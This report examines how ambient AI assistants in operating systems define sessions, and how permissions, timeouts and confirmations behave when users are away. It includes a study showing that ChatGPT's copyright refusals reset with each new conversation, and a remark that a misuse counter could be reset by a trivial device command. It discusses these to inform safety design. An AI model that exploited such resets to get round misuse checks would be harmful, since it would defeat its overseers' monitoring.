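# Session boundaries for always-available AI assistants in operating systems

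## What a session is and which safety rules rely on it

A session is a stretch of use that a system treats as one unit. Banking sites, phone apps and chatbots all have sessions, and developers attach safety rules to them. A user might sign in once per session, or grant a permission that lasts until the session ends. These rules suit software that people open, use and close, but are less suited to ambient assistants, which are AI assistants that are always available across apps and devices and may listen, watch or act without being opened first.

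In an invented case, a woman asks the assistant on her phone at 21:00 on a Tuesday whether a restaurant has a table for four on Friday. The assistant signs in to her account on a booking site and finds nothing. She tells it to keep looking and to book a table if somebody cancels. She says her last word at 21:04, puts the phone down and goes to bed. A program on the assistant company's servers checks the site every ten minutes, and at 02:10 it finds a cancellation and books the table. When did her session end?

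Each part of the story resembles something Google already sells. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) describes a user who asks Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, about the day's schedule while making coffee, then asks for some calendar events. Gemini Live passes that task to a background agent called Spark while the user gets ready. Spark also takes on scheduled jobs that run for days or weeks, and Joshi presents all of this as "a single, unbroken conversation". Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) says Spark keeps working after the user closes the laptop or locks the phone. Google designed Spark to ask before it spends money, but that check might not cover a restaurant reservation, which is usually free. Google has since renamed the agent Gemini Tasks and extended it to 184 more markets,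 according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026).

The woman's assistant can act in her name for five hours while she is asleep. Google's help page *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that users may be unable to stop a scheduled action that runs while they are offline.

### Five things called a session

A **login session** runs from when a user proves their identity until they log off. According to Microsoft, a successful sign-in to Windows creates the session and a token, a small record that programs carry to show which user they are running for. Windows counts the tokens, including the copies made for new processes, and deletes the session when none are left. So a background program that keeps its copy prevents Windows from deleting the session's record, even when nobody is at the keyboard. On phones, people rarely log off,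 and most stay signed in for as long as they own the device.

A **web session** connects a browser or app to an online service after sign-in. The service usually gets no signal when a user leaves, so it commonly relies on an idle timeout, which ends the session after a set time without activity. According to *Session Timeout*, a page from the web-security organisation OWASP, the server then marks the session invalid and destroys its data.

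NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US government's standard on digital identity, sets two time limits on a session. An inactivity timeout restarts whenever the user does something. An overall timeout runs from sign-in regardless of activity and restarts only when the user proves their identity again. The stated aim is to confirm that the user has not left without logging out. An app may also hold an access token, a credential that lets it use other services on the user's behalf, and this token can stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has gone. NIST therefore forbids services to treat the token alone as a sign that the user is present. An agent that uses such a token to book a restaurant table at 02:10 is acting on the woman's authority without evidence that she is awake.

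A **conversation**, for an AI assistant, is the text the model can see when it produces its next reply. Developers have reasons to cut it off. Jin, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *JOVE-ICE*, a design for AI glasses, point out that one endless context fills up with redundant material, takes more and more memory and makes response times unpredictable, while cutting too hard loses the thread. Their system ends a conversation at once if the user says something like "stop", or switches abruptly from asking questions to controlling the device. Otherwise it computes a score:

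S = t + 60d

Here t is the number of seconds of silence, and d is 1 if the user has taken the glasses off and 0 if not. The conversation ends when S reaches 120, which takes two minutes of silence if the user is wearing the glasses and one minute if not. In a test on 199 hand-labelled requests, the method found 33 of the 34 real boundaries and added two false ones.

That is a good result on a small private sample, and it serves its purpose of keeping the context short. But this boundary would be a poor basis for a safety rule, because in the test any device command, including "volume up", counted as the end of a session. If a developer attached a misuse counter to it, a user could reset the counter by asking the assistant to turn up the volume.

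A single assistant can have different session boundaries for voice and typed chats. *Homebot* (2026) describes a household assistant that starts a new voice session each time someone uses the wake word and clears that session after the exchange. Typed chats keep their history until the user resets it.

An **agent task** is a job the assistant carries out. According to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), automations "begin with your command and stop as soon as the task is finished". This boundary works for a ride home, but less well for one of Joshi's examples, a weekly meal plan that the assistant maintains for a family, because that task never finishes. Designers also disagree on how a task relates to the conversation that started it. In *Homebot*, the command that clears a chat also cancels any work in progress there, whereas Spark's jobs continue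 after the user stops talking.

Finally, a session can be a **period of activity** in usage statistics, which is what a company counts when it reports sessions per user. Google's *About Analytics sessions* gives a default limit of 30 minutes of inactivity and no maximum length. An app's session starts to time out when the app leaves the foreground, but the developer can let background events extend it, an option meant for uses such as navigation and music. Google's *How a web session is defined in Universal Analytics*, which covers an earlier version of the product, lists midnight and a return to the site through a different advertising campaign as endings. Those endings served the people reading the reports, but were presumably weak evidence of whether a user had stopped.

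The restaurant case now has five answers. Suppose the voice conversation closes after two minutes of silence, the booking site times out after 15 minutes without any action by the woman herself, and the assistant's app leaves the screen at 21:04.

| Sense of "session" | What ends it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two minutes of silence | 21:06 |
| Web session | 15 minutes without action by the user | 21:19 |
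| Period of activity | 30 minutes with the app off the screen | 21:34 |
| Agent task | The booking | 02:10 |
| Login session | Signing out | Still open at breakfast |

These times are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the booking site also counts the agent's visits as activity, a check every ten minutes keeps restarting the 15-minute timer, and the web session lasts until 02:25.

### How long is idle?

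*User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces the 30-minute convention to a 1995 study of web browsing. That study found an average of 9.3 minutes between a user's actions and added one and a half standard deviations to get a threshold of 25.5 minutes, which others later rounded up to 30. Researchers have since found the 25.5-minute threshold no better than random at identifying separate search tasks.

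Halfaker and colleagues looked for a better-founded way to decide how long a gap separates two sessions. They took timestamped logs of twelve kinds of activity, from Wikipedia edits to online games, and plotted the gaps between each person's actions on a logarithmic scale. Most of the plots had two humps, one of short gaps within a burst of activity and one of long gaps between bursts, with a valley at around an hour. They fitted a bell curve to each hump and set the threshold where a gap was equally likely to belong to either. Ten of the twelve thresholds fell between 29 and 115 minutes. The other two were 14 minutes for League of Legends matches and 335 minutes for questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They recommend an hour as a rule of thumb.

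Meiss, Duncan and colleagues recorded the web traffic of 967 users in a student dormitory over two months. In *What's in a Session* (2010), they concluded that timeouts cannot cleanly divide this traffic into sessions, and proposed following the links instead. Each page request normally includes the address of the page that led to it, so requests form trails, and one person can have several trails going at once.

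The two results conflict less than they seem to. Halfaker and colleagues mostly looked at one kind of action on one service at a time, where activity does come in bursts. Meiss and colleagues looked at everything a person did on the web, where bursts from different activities overlap. Even within a burst, a pause is weak evidence that someone has left. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) found that idling is very common in the middle of browsing sessions and that different ways of measuring inactivity give different answers.

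An ambient assistant looks much more like the dormitory than the game server, but its logs also mix the person's actions with the assistant's, a problem neither group had to solve. Halfaker and colleagues found a spike of gaps at exactly 18 minutes in their Wikipedia mobile data, attributed it to a few users who were probably automated, and deleted them. Automated actions would make up a large part of the logs of an assistant that works overnight, so someone would have to separate them from the person's actions before using any timeout to judge whether she has left.

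### What an operating system adds

An operating system controls which programs run and which files, sensors and accounts they can reach, and an assistant built into it can draw on all of these. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* explains that ordinary apps ask for access in narrow settings. For example, a messaging app requests the contacts list and a navigation app requests the location. An assistant needs many such things at once, and constantly. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Siri looked up a football schedule, searched old messages for a mention of coconut cookies and drafted an invitation to a group chat, all without the user touching an app. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) calls this a mediation layer,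 which selects what the model sees, keeps facts derived from it, authorises actions and decides where data goes.

Building an assistant into the operating system removes most of the cues that used to mark the end of a session. There is no app to close, and locking the screen does not stop work on a server. Cloud synchronisation lets a request move from phone to laptop, so putting one device down is not a reliable sign that the session has ended. The system may also miss a change of user. Chung and Badhe's threat model treats people with separate accounts differently from people who share one unlocked session, because account controls alone cannot tell apart the people sharing a session. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, adds that in a shared car or home, a stored instruction may remain after the session has ended and the speaker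 has left, and later affect somebody else.

### The argument to test

Put together, this gives a short argument that session-based safety rules will work badly in ambient assistants.

1. Several safety rules count or reset per session.
2. An ambient assistant has no single natural session.
3. So those rules will fire too often, too rarely or never.

Four kinds of safety rule rely on sessions. Permission rules require the assistant to ask before it reads certain data or takes certain actions, and the answer then applies for a while. Usage limits cap how much a person can do with the assistant before having to wait or stop. Misuse monitoring checks a stretch of activity for harmful requests or errors that build up. Wellbeing rules, such as break reminders, apply when a person has been talking to the assistant for a long time.

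How far the first step holds depends on the product, and outsiders can often only infer it. *The Violation State* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly triggered copyright refusals in more than 30 separate ChatGPT conversations. The effect lingered within a conversation, even blocking a harmless picture of a coffee cup. Each new conversation started afresh, with no warning to the account and no sign of closer scrutiny. The paper concludes that this safety behaviour is tied to the conversation, not the user. It acknowledges that OpenAI may run slower checks on whole accounts that the experiment was too short to reveal, so the finding supports the first step only for the behaviour observed.

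The second step depends on the word "single". Halfaker and colleagues give good reason to think that a person's own activity comes in natural bursts, and a rule about that activity could use them. But those bursts don't show when an overnight task ends, or whether the same person is still speaking.

For the third step, hypothetical cases can illustrate each failure. If a permission lasts for one conversation and every wake word opens a new one, someone who speaks to a kitchen assistant thirty times a day could face the same question thirty times, and will soon stop reading it. If the permission lasts for the login session instead, the user may be asked only once in the life of the phone. A reminder set to appear after two hours of unbroken conversation never reaches a person who talks to the assistant for six hours a day in five-minute exchanges. And if background work counts as activity,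 the woman in the restaurant case could get a reminder to take a break at 23:00, when she is asleep.

Invented cases show only that the failures are possible. The third step does not strictly follow from the first two, because a developer can specify which kind of session a rule means and choose one that fits the rule's purpose. A developer can also drop sessions and count over a rolling window, a fixed-length period ending at the present moment, such as the last 24 hours. Such rules could work just as well in an assistant with no natural session. Whether the argument holds for a given rule depends on what the product counts and what the rule is meant to prevent.

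## When current assistants start, stop and keep working

The second step of that argument was that an ambient assistant has no single natural session. The products on sale or in trials at the start of December 2026 are a fair test of that claim. Four facts matter about each product: what starts it, what stops it, what it does while the user is away, and what carries over when the user switches devices.

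### Siri AI

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, in June. An iPhone user can start it by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen. On an iPad or Mac, it is in Spotlight, the system's search box. Someone wearing a Vision Pro headset can look at Siri and start talking.

These are all deliberate acts, so the user mostly decides when Siri AI starts. But an Apple Watch can suggest continuing a recent conversation unprompted, and Siri automatically proofreads text as people type in most apps. A user would not notice the proofreading start or stop.

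The announcement lists many ways to start a Siri conversation but none to end one, perhaps because a conversation no longer needs an ending. A new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, Apple's online storage, so a user can start on a Mac and continue on an iPhone or a watch. The user can also return to Monday's chat on Thursday and continue it with a new question. A developer who wants a rule to last until the conversation ends would have to decide whether that means when the user closes the Mac, when a long silence begins, or when the user deletes the chat.

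Syncing also makes it harder to tell whether two requests are duplicates. In *The standalone Siri app and cross-surface continuity*, a question for Apple's developer site, a developer asks how to avoid duplicate effects when a user invokes the same action from different places and devices. Suppose a man asks Siri on his Mac to pay his rent, sees nothing happen because the connection is slow, and asks again on his phone. If each device starts afresh, he may pay twice. An identifier attached to each request would let the payment app ignore an exact copy, such as one the Mac resends when the connection returns, but the request from the phone is new and would have a different identifier. The app would have to guess whether he meant to pay once or twice, and it could guess well only if it had a record that both requests belonged to the same stretch of use.

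Apple released Siri AI as an English-language beta on 14 September 2026. Telecompaper's *Apple launches Siri AI into beta* reported that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October. Apple is initially withholding Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, although its June announcement had promised it to watch owners there. Apple also said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China while it works through regulatory requirements.

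### Siri Recap and Live Rewind

Two other Apple features, which use the microphones of the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, come closer to listening all day. According to Apple's support page, Siri Recap "ambiently takes notes on your conversations" and turns them into short summaries. The user switches it on, then controls it by hand or sets a schedule based on time, place or both. Apple's examples are "only at work" and "never at night". The watch notifies the user whenever the schedule starts or stops the feature. At the end of the day, the iPhone shows a reminder that points to the new summaries, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026).

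This is the clearest session among these products. The user chooses it in advance, in terms meaningful to her, and learns when it begins and ends.

It contains several less visible boundaries, though. A small model on the watch checks whether the sound it picks up is a conversation involving the wearer. Recap pauses if she is playing music or taking a call through headphones, and it pauses for nearby conversations when noise cancellation is on. It also needs the paired iPhone, so it stops working if she walks away from her phone. Apple promises notices for scheduled starts and stops but mentions none for these interruptions. A wearer with a nine-to-five schedule could therefore assume she has notes on the whole day when Recap missed three hours of it.

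She loses some notes because of that mistake. A schedule can also include too much. "Only at work" is a reasonable choice for meetings, but it also covers a colleague sharing bad news over lunch, because it depends on where the user is rather than on what people want to keep private.

Processing can also continue after a conversation ends. The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the iPhone, which transcribes and condenses it. The condensed text then goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, which generate the summary and send it back. If the user syncs through iCloud, the summary also appears on her other devices, and deleting it on one removes it from all.

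Live Rewind seems to have the shortest session. When the user double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch, a chime sounds and the watch shows a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the user saves it or asks Siri about it.

But those 15 seconds come before the press. To show a user who presses at 12:00:15 what somebody said at 12:00:00, the watch must already have been holding the sound. Apple says that audio flows into a protected buffer on the chip, which the operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot read, and that Live Rewind does not keep transcribing in the background. Transcription therefore has a clear start, but the buffer is a rolling window, so a user could not point to the moment when listening began. Apple's statement that Live Rewind "only activates" on a double-press is a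 fair description of the transcription but a less accurate one of the microphone's activity.

Neither feature had reached general release by 5 December 2026. Developers received both on 3 November in the first beta of watchOS 27.3, the watch's next software update, and MacRumors' *First iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported public betas two days later. Espósito's *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (2026) still listed them as upcoming on 22 November. The matching iPhone update was in its third beta at the start of December, and Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) expected the finished version in mid-December. Both features will launch in English, for adults only. Apple does not offer them in China and will not initially offer them in the EU.

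### Gemini Spark

Google's Spark does far more without its user. Its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, distinguishes a task, which is a goal, from a schedule, which determines when the work happens. A task starts when the user describes it. A schedule can start work at a set time, such as 8:00 every morning, or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight.

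Login sessions, web sessions and conversations all begin when the user does something, but an event trigger lets someone else open the session. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the launch post for Australia, suggests telling Spark to update a travel spreadsheet whenever a booking confirmation arrives by email. A hotel can then start a run by sending a confirmation, perhaps weeks after the user last thought about the instruction.

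When Spark is working in Chrome on the user's computer, pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing but doesn't cancel the task. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, and may switch to a remote browser running on another computer, use a different tool, or give up. To cancel the task itself, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's text box, but could easily believe the task is over once the browsing stops.

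Schedules have their own pause control. Turning Spark off pauses every task and schedule without deleting any, and turning it back on resumes them automatically. Someone who turns Spark off to stop a daily news digest, then turns it on months later to plan a trip, will get the digest again, along with anything else they set up and forgot. If a user's subscription lapses, schedules pause but tasks already in progress finish.

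Google's pages are unclear about whether Spark keeps working when the user's device is off. Google advertises Spark as working with the laptop closed or the phone locked, and the help page says it may switch to the remote browser if the user closes or turns off a computer halfway through a task. But the same page's notes on turning Spark off say that schedules will not run "if your device is off". Google may mean only schedules that need something on that device, or the line may be a mistake. Users cannot tell from these pages whether switching off a phone will prevent a run scheduled for 8:00 the next morning.

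The help page also warns that Spark users may be unable to stop scheduled runs while offline, and it calls active supervision the most important protection against risk. The Australian post advertises work that gets done "even while you're sleeping". A sleeping user can't actively supervise a task, so the advice and the advertisement can apply to the same task only if Spark stops and waits at the points where supervision matters.

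Google designed Spark to ask before it submits web forms, sends messages or spends money. Booking a restaurant table online usually means submitting a form, so in the restaurant case a cautious agent of this kind would stop at 02:10 and wait for the woman to wake up. By breakfast another diner may have taken the table, and the agent would have followed her wishes about supervision but failed at the job. While it waited, the task would be neither running nor finished, and an idle timeout that treated the wait as inactivity might close the task just before she said yes.

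Users can also reach Spark from the web, the phone app and the Mac app. Once they have set it up on a Mac, they can use another device to tell it to do things on that Mac. The remote browser saves cookies, including those that keep users signed in to websites, so a web session started in one task can continue in the next. Google may delete this data for privacy, and users can delete it at any time. Spark is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

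### Screen automation on Android

Google also has a more contained way of acting for people, called screen automation. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes it as a beta feature in which Gemini books rides and orders food or groceries by reading and tapping apps' screens. Google limits it to Pixel 10 phones and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, and to adults in the US and Korea. It supports the Pixels only in the US.

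The user starts a task by asking Gemini, either in the app or after saying "Hey Google". Gemini then works inside a virtual phone, a second simulated screen that runs on the real phone, and keeps working if the user closes the chat. The user can open a live view, take control or stop the task from a notification. Gemini generally leaves the last step, such as placing the order, to the user.

Closing the conversation leaves the task running, as with Spark, but here the task is short and has a recognisable end. But if Gemini fills a grocery cart and the user never completes the order, the items may stay there after the task ends. A week later, someone else in the household could open the app and pay for them without knowing that an assistant chose them.

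### Microsoft's agent workspace

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a preview feature for people who test early versions of Windows. Each agent gets its own user account and desktop, and works in a separate Windows session while the user continues in their own. An administrator has to enable the feature, which then applies to everyone who uses that PC.

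Giving the assistant its own account is a sensible answer to one problem from the previous section, the difficulty of separating the person's actions from the assistant's. Microsoft says it wants anyone to be able to observe what an agent does and distinguish it from what the user does. Separate accounts let Windows keep that distinction from the start, so nobody has to reconstruct it later from a mixed log.

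The preview had problems ending sessions. Microsoft warned in its list of known issues that Windows would not go to sleep while Copilot, its assistant, had an active conversation. A user who tried to shut down could see the message "Someone else is still using this PC", with a warning that this other person might lose unsaved work. The other user was the agent, which had its own account and session, but the message could confuse someone who was alone at home. Microsoft advised closing the conversation or quitting Copilot from the system tray. On some PCs managed by companies, the agent's account profile stayed on the disk after the conversation closed.

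Each bug comes from linking two boundaries that had been separate. An open conversation kept a login session open, which kept the machine awake. People who walk away from a chat usually consider it over, even if they haven't closed anything, but Windows had no way to detect that. Microsoft last updated the page in December 2025 and may have fixed these bugs since. The design problem would remain for any agent that works on the user's own computer, because somebody must decide whether an unfinished task justifies keeping the computer running.

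### Copilot and Autopilot in late 2026

Microsoft's newer agents avoid that problem by working somewhere else. In June Microsoft (2026) introduced "always-on agents" called Autopilots, which have their own identity and stay active in the background. In September it announced a Copilot app that combines chat, coding, the Office programs, a tool for longer jobs called Cowork and an agent named Autopilot, according to *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026). Autopilot began to reach members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, on 17 November, according to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026).

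An Autopilot looks at the user's commitments and colleagues, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves it. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) explains that it then runs in the cloud around the clock, even when the user's laptop is off. It can watch for updates, send a daily status email and move projects forward over several weeks. People can also call on it by name in a chat on Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging service, to draft a document or book a meeting for the group.

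With this arrangement the user can switch off her computer without interrupting the agent, but she also loses a clue that it is still working. When a PC won't go to sleep, its owner may be annoyed, but she can tell that something is still running. An agent in a data centre could be chasing a supplier on her behalf while her laptop is off, and nothing about the laptop would show it.

The one approval at the start also has to cover a lot. A user who approves "keep this procurement on track" in November has started a task that could still be sending reminders in January. Microsoft designed Autopilot to return some decisions to the user, and to check before it submits an expense report. An organisation's administrators decide whether the agent's actions go through automatically, and whether its sessions run only in the cloud or also on company-managed devices. If they allow devices, they again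 face the problem of what to do when a computer goes to sleep.

Those administrators get a dashboard that includes "session trends". Microsoft advertises the agent as working 24 hours a day, so a session here is presumably a unit that the company chose for counting usage.

The rest of the new app also blurs the boundary between talking and delegating. When a user types a question into Copilot's Home screen, Copilot may suggest moving it from Chat to Cowork if the job looks complicated. If she agrees, the task moves without her having to start again, and she can later pick up her work where she left it. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, she can pause, adjust or stop Cowork at any time. A rule that counted only chat messages would miss everything that happened after the task moved to Cowork.

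### Agents outside the operating system

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that are not part of one company's operating system. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* describes Muse as "always running" and constantly looking for ways to help. The reviewer gave it access to an inbox, where it found an important message the reviewer had missed. They drafted a reply together, and Muse sent it. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on its own initiative through the accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

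For agents like these, the important start is the day the user connects an account. Apple can pause Recap when headphones go on because it makes the watch, the headphones and the software that connects them. An agent that works through an online mailbox has little use for such signals, and locking the phone presumably doesn't affect it. Disconnecting the mailbox would stop the agent more firmly, but people rarely do that when they go to bed.

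A person can also use several agents at once. If a woman has both Spark and Muse watching her inbox and pauses Spark for the weekend, Muse keeps working. A friend who writes on Saturday still gets an AI reply, although the woman thought she had switched those replies off.

### The boundaries side by side

| Product | What starts it | What stops it | While the user is away | On other devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
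| Siri AI | Voice, button, swipe or search box | No fixed end; old chats stay open to new questions | Mostly waits | Conversations sync through iCloud |
| Siri Recap (beta) | Schedule by time or place, or a manual switch | Schedule or switch; also pauses for headphones and stops without the iPhone | Finishes summaries of what it heard | Summaries sync |
| Live Rewind (beta) | Double-press, after the buffer has already filled | Text vanishes about 30 seconds after the screen dims | Shows nothing | Only saved text syncs |
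| Gemini Spark | A request, a set time or an event | Completion or cancellation; schedules repeat until the user pauses them | Works in the cloud, and may wait for confirmation | Users can direct it from web, phone or Mac |
| Android screen automation | A request | Completion, or the user's Stop button | Continues after the chat closes | Stays on the phone |
| Windows agent workspace (2025 preview) | A task for an agent, once an administrator has enabled the feature | Closing the conversation or quitting Copilot | Works in its own Windows session | Stays on the PC |
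| Microsoft Autopilot | The user's approval of a plan | No natural end for routines | Works in the cloud with the laptop off | Available through Microsoft's online apps |
| Muse | Sign-up and access to the user's data | No routine end | Looks for things the user has missed | Not tied to one operating system |

An invented office worker uses Recap, Siri, Spark and Autopilot. At 18:00 he shuts his laptop, puts on his headphones and leaves the building. Recap stops because he set it to "only at work", and the headphones would have paused it anyway. He can continue his conversation with Siri on his phone. Spark's weekly search for local events will run on Friday morning as usual, and Autopilot is still waiting for a supplier to answer. He has done about as much as a person can to show that he has finished for the day, but only Recap has stopped in response.

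The claim that ambient assistants have no natural session therefore holds for an assistant as a whole, but is too strong for single features. Recap's schedule is a good session, and so is one grocery order through screen automation, because each feature does one kind of thing and the company could choose a boundary to suit it. A whole assistant has separate boundaries for listening, talking, working and staying signed in, and they do not coincide. Some of these boundaries are invisible to the user, and some of the activities restart without her.

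## How long a permission should last

When an assistant asks to read a mailbox or use an account, a designer can make the user's permission last for a single use, for as long as the user has the app open, for one task, until a set date, or until someone withdraws it. The last option is called a standing permission.

The differences show up after the user leaves. In the restaurant case, the woman stopped talking at 21:04 and a table came free at 02:10. Suppose she had let the assistant use her account on the booking site.

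| Permission | When it ends | What happens at 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | After the first search, at 21:00 | The assistant cannot book |
| While in use | When she puts the phone down | The assistant cannot book |
| For one task | When the assistant has booked a table | It books, and the permission ends |
| Until a date | On Friday evening | It books, and could book again before Friday |
| Standing | When she withdraws it | It books, and could still book tables next year |

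The two shortest permissions are the most cautious, but the assistant can't do the job she gave it with either of them. The task permission fits best, although Android does not offer it for a phone's sensors and the Windows preview does not offer it for files.

### Android's "Only this time"

Since Android 11, released in 2020, users can tap "Only this time" when an app asks for the location, microphone or camera. A student might do this when opening a recording app at the start of a lecture. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, a guide for app makers, explains how long the permission lasts.

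1. While the app is on the screen, it can use the microphone.
2. If she switches to another app, the recorder keeps its access for "a short period of time". A developer who tested this for CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) put the period at less than a minute.
3. If the recorder started a foreground service while it was on the screen, it keeps its access until that service stops. A foreground service is work that continues off the screen while Android shows a persistent notification, so the app can record for two hours from inside her bag.
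4. After the access has lapsed, Android asks her again the next time she opens the app and tries to record.

She can also withdraw the permission in the phone's settings, which closes the app even if a foreground service is running.

"This time" can therefore mean 40 seconds or two hours, depending largely on how the developer built the app. Android code hosted by the e Foundation, which develops an Android-based phone system, ends this "one-time permission session" when the app has been inactive. The student's own activity doesn't matter, so if she fell asleep, the session would continue until the service stopped.

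CommonsWare reported that when a one-time permission expired, Android sometimes also cancelled the app's alarms and scheduled jobs. Google may have changed this since 2020, but an assistant built on the same mechanism could lose a reminder to take medicine because its camera permission expired.

### "While in use" when nobody is using it

Android's dialog also lets a user grant access while the app is in use. The app then has access only in the foreground, and it normally can't get around this limit by starting a microphone service from the background. However, Android's developer documentation lists several exemptions, including for the app that provides the phone's voice assistant and for services that the system starts.

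The exemption is reasonable because a voice assistant has to respond to people who haven't opened it. But it removes the limit from the program that would run into it most often. A user can see when a map app is in use, but for an ambient assistant, "in use" could mean that the user is speaking to it, that it is listening for its name, that it is working on a job, or just that the user has never switched it off, in which case a "while in use" permission would always apply.

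The phrase means even less on a server. The program that checks for a restaurant table every ten minutes runs without a screen, and it uses an account rather than a microphone, so Android's rule doesn't apply to it.

Android has a second safeguard, which resets an app's sensitive permissions if nobody has used the app for a few months. This works well for a forgotten game, but an assistant that reads out the weather every morning never counts as unused, so it would keep its camera access even if the user hadn't needed it for months. The system could fix this by timing each permission separately and resetting camera access when the camera goes unused.

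### Always, every time or never

Microsoft states that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but the settings in its agent workspace preview have no option to grant access for a set period. For each agent, a user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

"Allow Always" has no time limit. "Ask every time" limits access, but it prompts the user whenever the agent needs the folders. She can't allow access for the afternoon, or until the agent has finished sorting her holiday photos. The news site Windows Latest also pointed out that a user has to share all six folders or none, so an agent that needs Pictures also gets any tax returns in Documents.

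Microsoft relies more on letting users withdraw permission. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), it promises that users can revoke an agent's access at any time and that the agent may ask for further approval before sensitive actions. Its February 2026 plan, *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, extends this approach to ordinary apps. Under the plan, Windows will ask before an app opens files, uses the camera or microphone, or installs unexpected software. Users will be able to see which apps have access and change their minds later. Microsoft will introduce these changes in phases, starting by showing users and administrators how apps and agents behave.

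These changes help someone who looks at the list. But withdrawing a permission depends on the user remembering that she gave it, whereas a time limit works even if she has forgotten. The February plan has no expiry dates, so no setting puts the "time bound" principle into practice.

Refusals also vary in how long they last. Windows Latest noticed that the preview's pop-up offered "Not now" where the settings page offered "Never allow". Android treats repeated refusals as final and stops showing the dialog after a user denies the same permission more than once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, recommends that tools separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Suppose an assistant offers to email a user's landlord about a leak, and she says no. If she disliked the wording, she might still welcome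 a text message. If she doesn't want to contact the landlord at all, the assistant should apply her refusal to texts and phone calls as well.

### What Spark asks about

Google's Spark combines permissions of three lengths. Chrome asks the user for permission to connect the first time Spark needs to browse the web on a computer, and the connection then stays in place. Spark also asks before each task that involves browsing. Within a task, it is designed to ask again before certain actions. Google's list of these actions includes the forms, messages and purchases mentioned earlier, as well as changes to the user's data and signing in to websites with a Google account.

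This is better than a single choice between "always" and "every time" because the user makes the broad decision rarely and the specific ones when they arise. The prompt at the start of a task also lets the user review the plan before Spark shares personal information with the sites it has chosen.

Google doesn't promise that Spark will always ask. Before the launch, Android Authority reported on a leaked welcome screen with a warning that Spark could sometimes share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. In its later help page, Google includes purchases among the actions that Spark is designed to confirm, but warns that the safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. Users should probably treat confirmations as likely rather than certain, especially for jobs that run while they are away.

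Users have a growing number of agent actions to confirm. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reported that the agent can now phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. Users can set a hard spending cap in advance, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). A cap limits the damage from a bad purchase even if the user doesn't read the confirmation prompt, but it needs a period as well as an amount. An agent that buys groceries twice a week can spend $400 in four weeks under a cap of $50 per order, whereas a cap of $50 per month would limit it to $50 each month.

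### Do people read the prompts?

Privacy International argues for keeping some friction. It wants assistants to have "minimal and momentary access" to data, with no button that accepts everything at once, and to stop for approval before potentially damaging actions such as sharing data. It also warns that a company that makes both the assistant and the operating system may be tempted to remove these checks. The usual reply is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them and so are no longer protected by them.

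Evidence for that reply comes from Android in 2012, when the system listed an app's permissions as the user installed it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and ran a laboratory study. According to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012), 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation, and 42% did not know that permissions existed. Android now asks for a permission when an app needs it, so these figures are a poor guide to today's prompts, but they do show that a company can display a permission to millions of people without most of them considering it.

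Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

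Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully or approve them out of habit. If 93% of requests are reasonable, a user who studies every one will also approve 93%. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know which requests should have been refused.

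People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous. In the same survey, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were software professionals describing their own habits, so ordinary users may be less careful.

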